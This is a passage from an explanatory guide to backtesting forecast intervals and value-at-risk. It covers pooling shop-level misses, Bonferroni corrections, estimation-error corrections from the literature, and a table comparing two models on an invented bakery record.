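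The checker can treat the day as the unit, adding up the misses of all shops on each day and estimating the uncertainty from how much the daily totals vary. If turbulent days come in runs, the checker can make this estimate by resampling blocks of consecutive days. The results for individual shops still matter, because opposite errors can cancel in the pooled rate, as in M4.

### Many tests at once

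Testing the 50 shops separately at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average, even if every forecast were right. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% per shop here. A shop with 1,000 forecasts then fails at 22 misses instead of 16. The invented record, with 21 misses, would clearly fail if tested alone but would narrowly pass as one of fifty shops. The correction fails to detect many real faults when there are many tests and few misses per test.

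The same applies to testing several quantile levels. Any miss at the 0.995 level is also a miss at the 0.99 level, so the tests are strongly related and Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary. Joint tests of several levels avoid this, and Gordy and McNeil cite a comparative study of them. The invented record involves only two tests of the limits, one per tail, and the upper tail's 0.07% is far below the corrected threshold of 2.5%.

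### The forecasts or the model behind them

A backtest can check whether the issued intervals had the promised coverage, or whether the forecaster's model would have had that coverage if its parameters were exactly right. Estimation error counts as a fault only in the first case.

Diebold and colleagues deliberately test the issued forecasts. Some forecasts, such as those in surveys of economists, do not come from a model at all, and the method then needs no adjustment for estimation error. Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk*, address the question about the model. They split the difference between the observed and expected number of misses into three parts:

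- ordinary chance, which would remain with a perfect model;
- estimation risk, from errors in the parameters;
- model risk, from a model that is wrong even with its best parameters.

Standard tests allow only for ordinary chance, so they can reject a correct model too often. If the forecaster estimates the model once on n observations and then checks T forecasts, the variance of the number of misses, divided by T, is approximately

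α(1 − α) + (T/n) × c,

where c depends on how uncertain the parameters are and how strongly they affect the probability of a miss. For normal data with only the standard deviation unknown, c is about 0.0019 for a limit with a 1% miss rate, while α(1 − α) is 0.0099. Testing 1,000 forecasts with a model estimated on 500 observations therefore raises the variance by about 39%. A test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate then rejects a correct model about 10% of the time.

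Re-estimating the model as the record grows partly averages out the errors. With T/n = 2, the multiplier of c falls from 2 to 0.83 for a moving window and to 0.90 for a growing one. Re-estimation also adds a term to the formula, which can raise or lower the variance.

For a standard GARCH model estimated on 250 days and tested on 500, Escanciano and Olmo find that the false-alarm rate can be 14% instead of the intended 5%. Their correction works well at the 5% and 10% VaR levels. At the 1% level, misses are so few that the approximation behind both the corrected and uncorrected tests is poor.

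Barendse and colleagues extend the correction to tests of expected shortfall and to longer horizons. In their simulations, uncorrected tests rejected correct models up to 36% of the time instead of 5%, while corrected tests did so at most 15% of the time. The correction also made the tests somewhat less likely to detect faulty models.

Their application to the FTSE 100 share index shows why the choice of question matters. They tested 97.5% VaR forecasts for the two years from July 2007, which included the financial crisis. For a GARCH model estimated on 500 days, correcting the count test for estimation error raised the p-value from 0.02 to 0.12, so the test no longer rejected the model. But every model they compared missed on at least 4.5% of days, when the intended rate was 2.5%. A bank relying on the forecasts would have had those misses whatever their cause.

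Forecast users should therefore test the forecasts as issued, without the correction. The correction helps a forecaster decide whether to replace a model or estimate it on more data. It does not account for the extra misses that estimation error causes on average. *Backtesting and estimation error* (Tsafack and Cataldo, 2021) proposes a separate adjustment for those.

In the invented record, the conclusion about the upper limit would hold even if estimation error doubled the variance of the count, because 14 misses would still be almost three standard deviations above the expected 5.

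### What to report

Suppose the forecaster tries another model on the same 1,000 days, and its intervals widen more in volatile periods. The table gives most of the numbers, also invented, that a reader needs to compare the two models. Widths and scores are in loaves.

| | Expected | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses below | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Misses above | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Overall miss rate (95% interval) | 1% | 2.1% (1.3% to 3.2%) | 1.1% (0.55% to 2.0%) |
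| Misses on the most volatile fifth of days | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Misses on all other days | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average width on the most volatile fifth | | 110 | 150 |
| Average width on all other days | | 98 | 100 |
| Average width overall | | 100 | 110 |
| Average interval score | | 150 | 130 |

The alternative intervals are 10% wider on average, with nearly all of the extra width on volatile days, and their score is 20 loaves lower. Misses add an average of 50 loaves a day to the current model's score, and 12 of those 50 come from its largest miss, which was by 60 loaves. The alternative model missed by 40 loaves on the same day, which adds 8 to its score. Without that day, the current model would score 138 and the alternative 122, so the alternative would still score better.

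The confidence intervals for the miss rates assume that misses are independent. The current model's misses cluster in volatile periods, so the uncertainty about its miss rate is probably larger than the table shows. The forecaster should state below the table the dates the record covers, how often the model was re-estimated, and how many other models, levels and groupings were tried.
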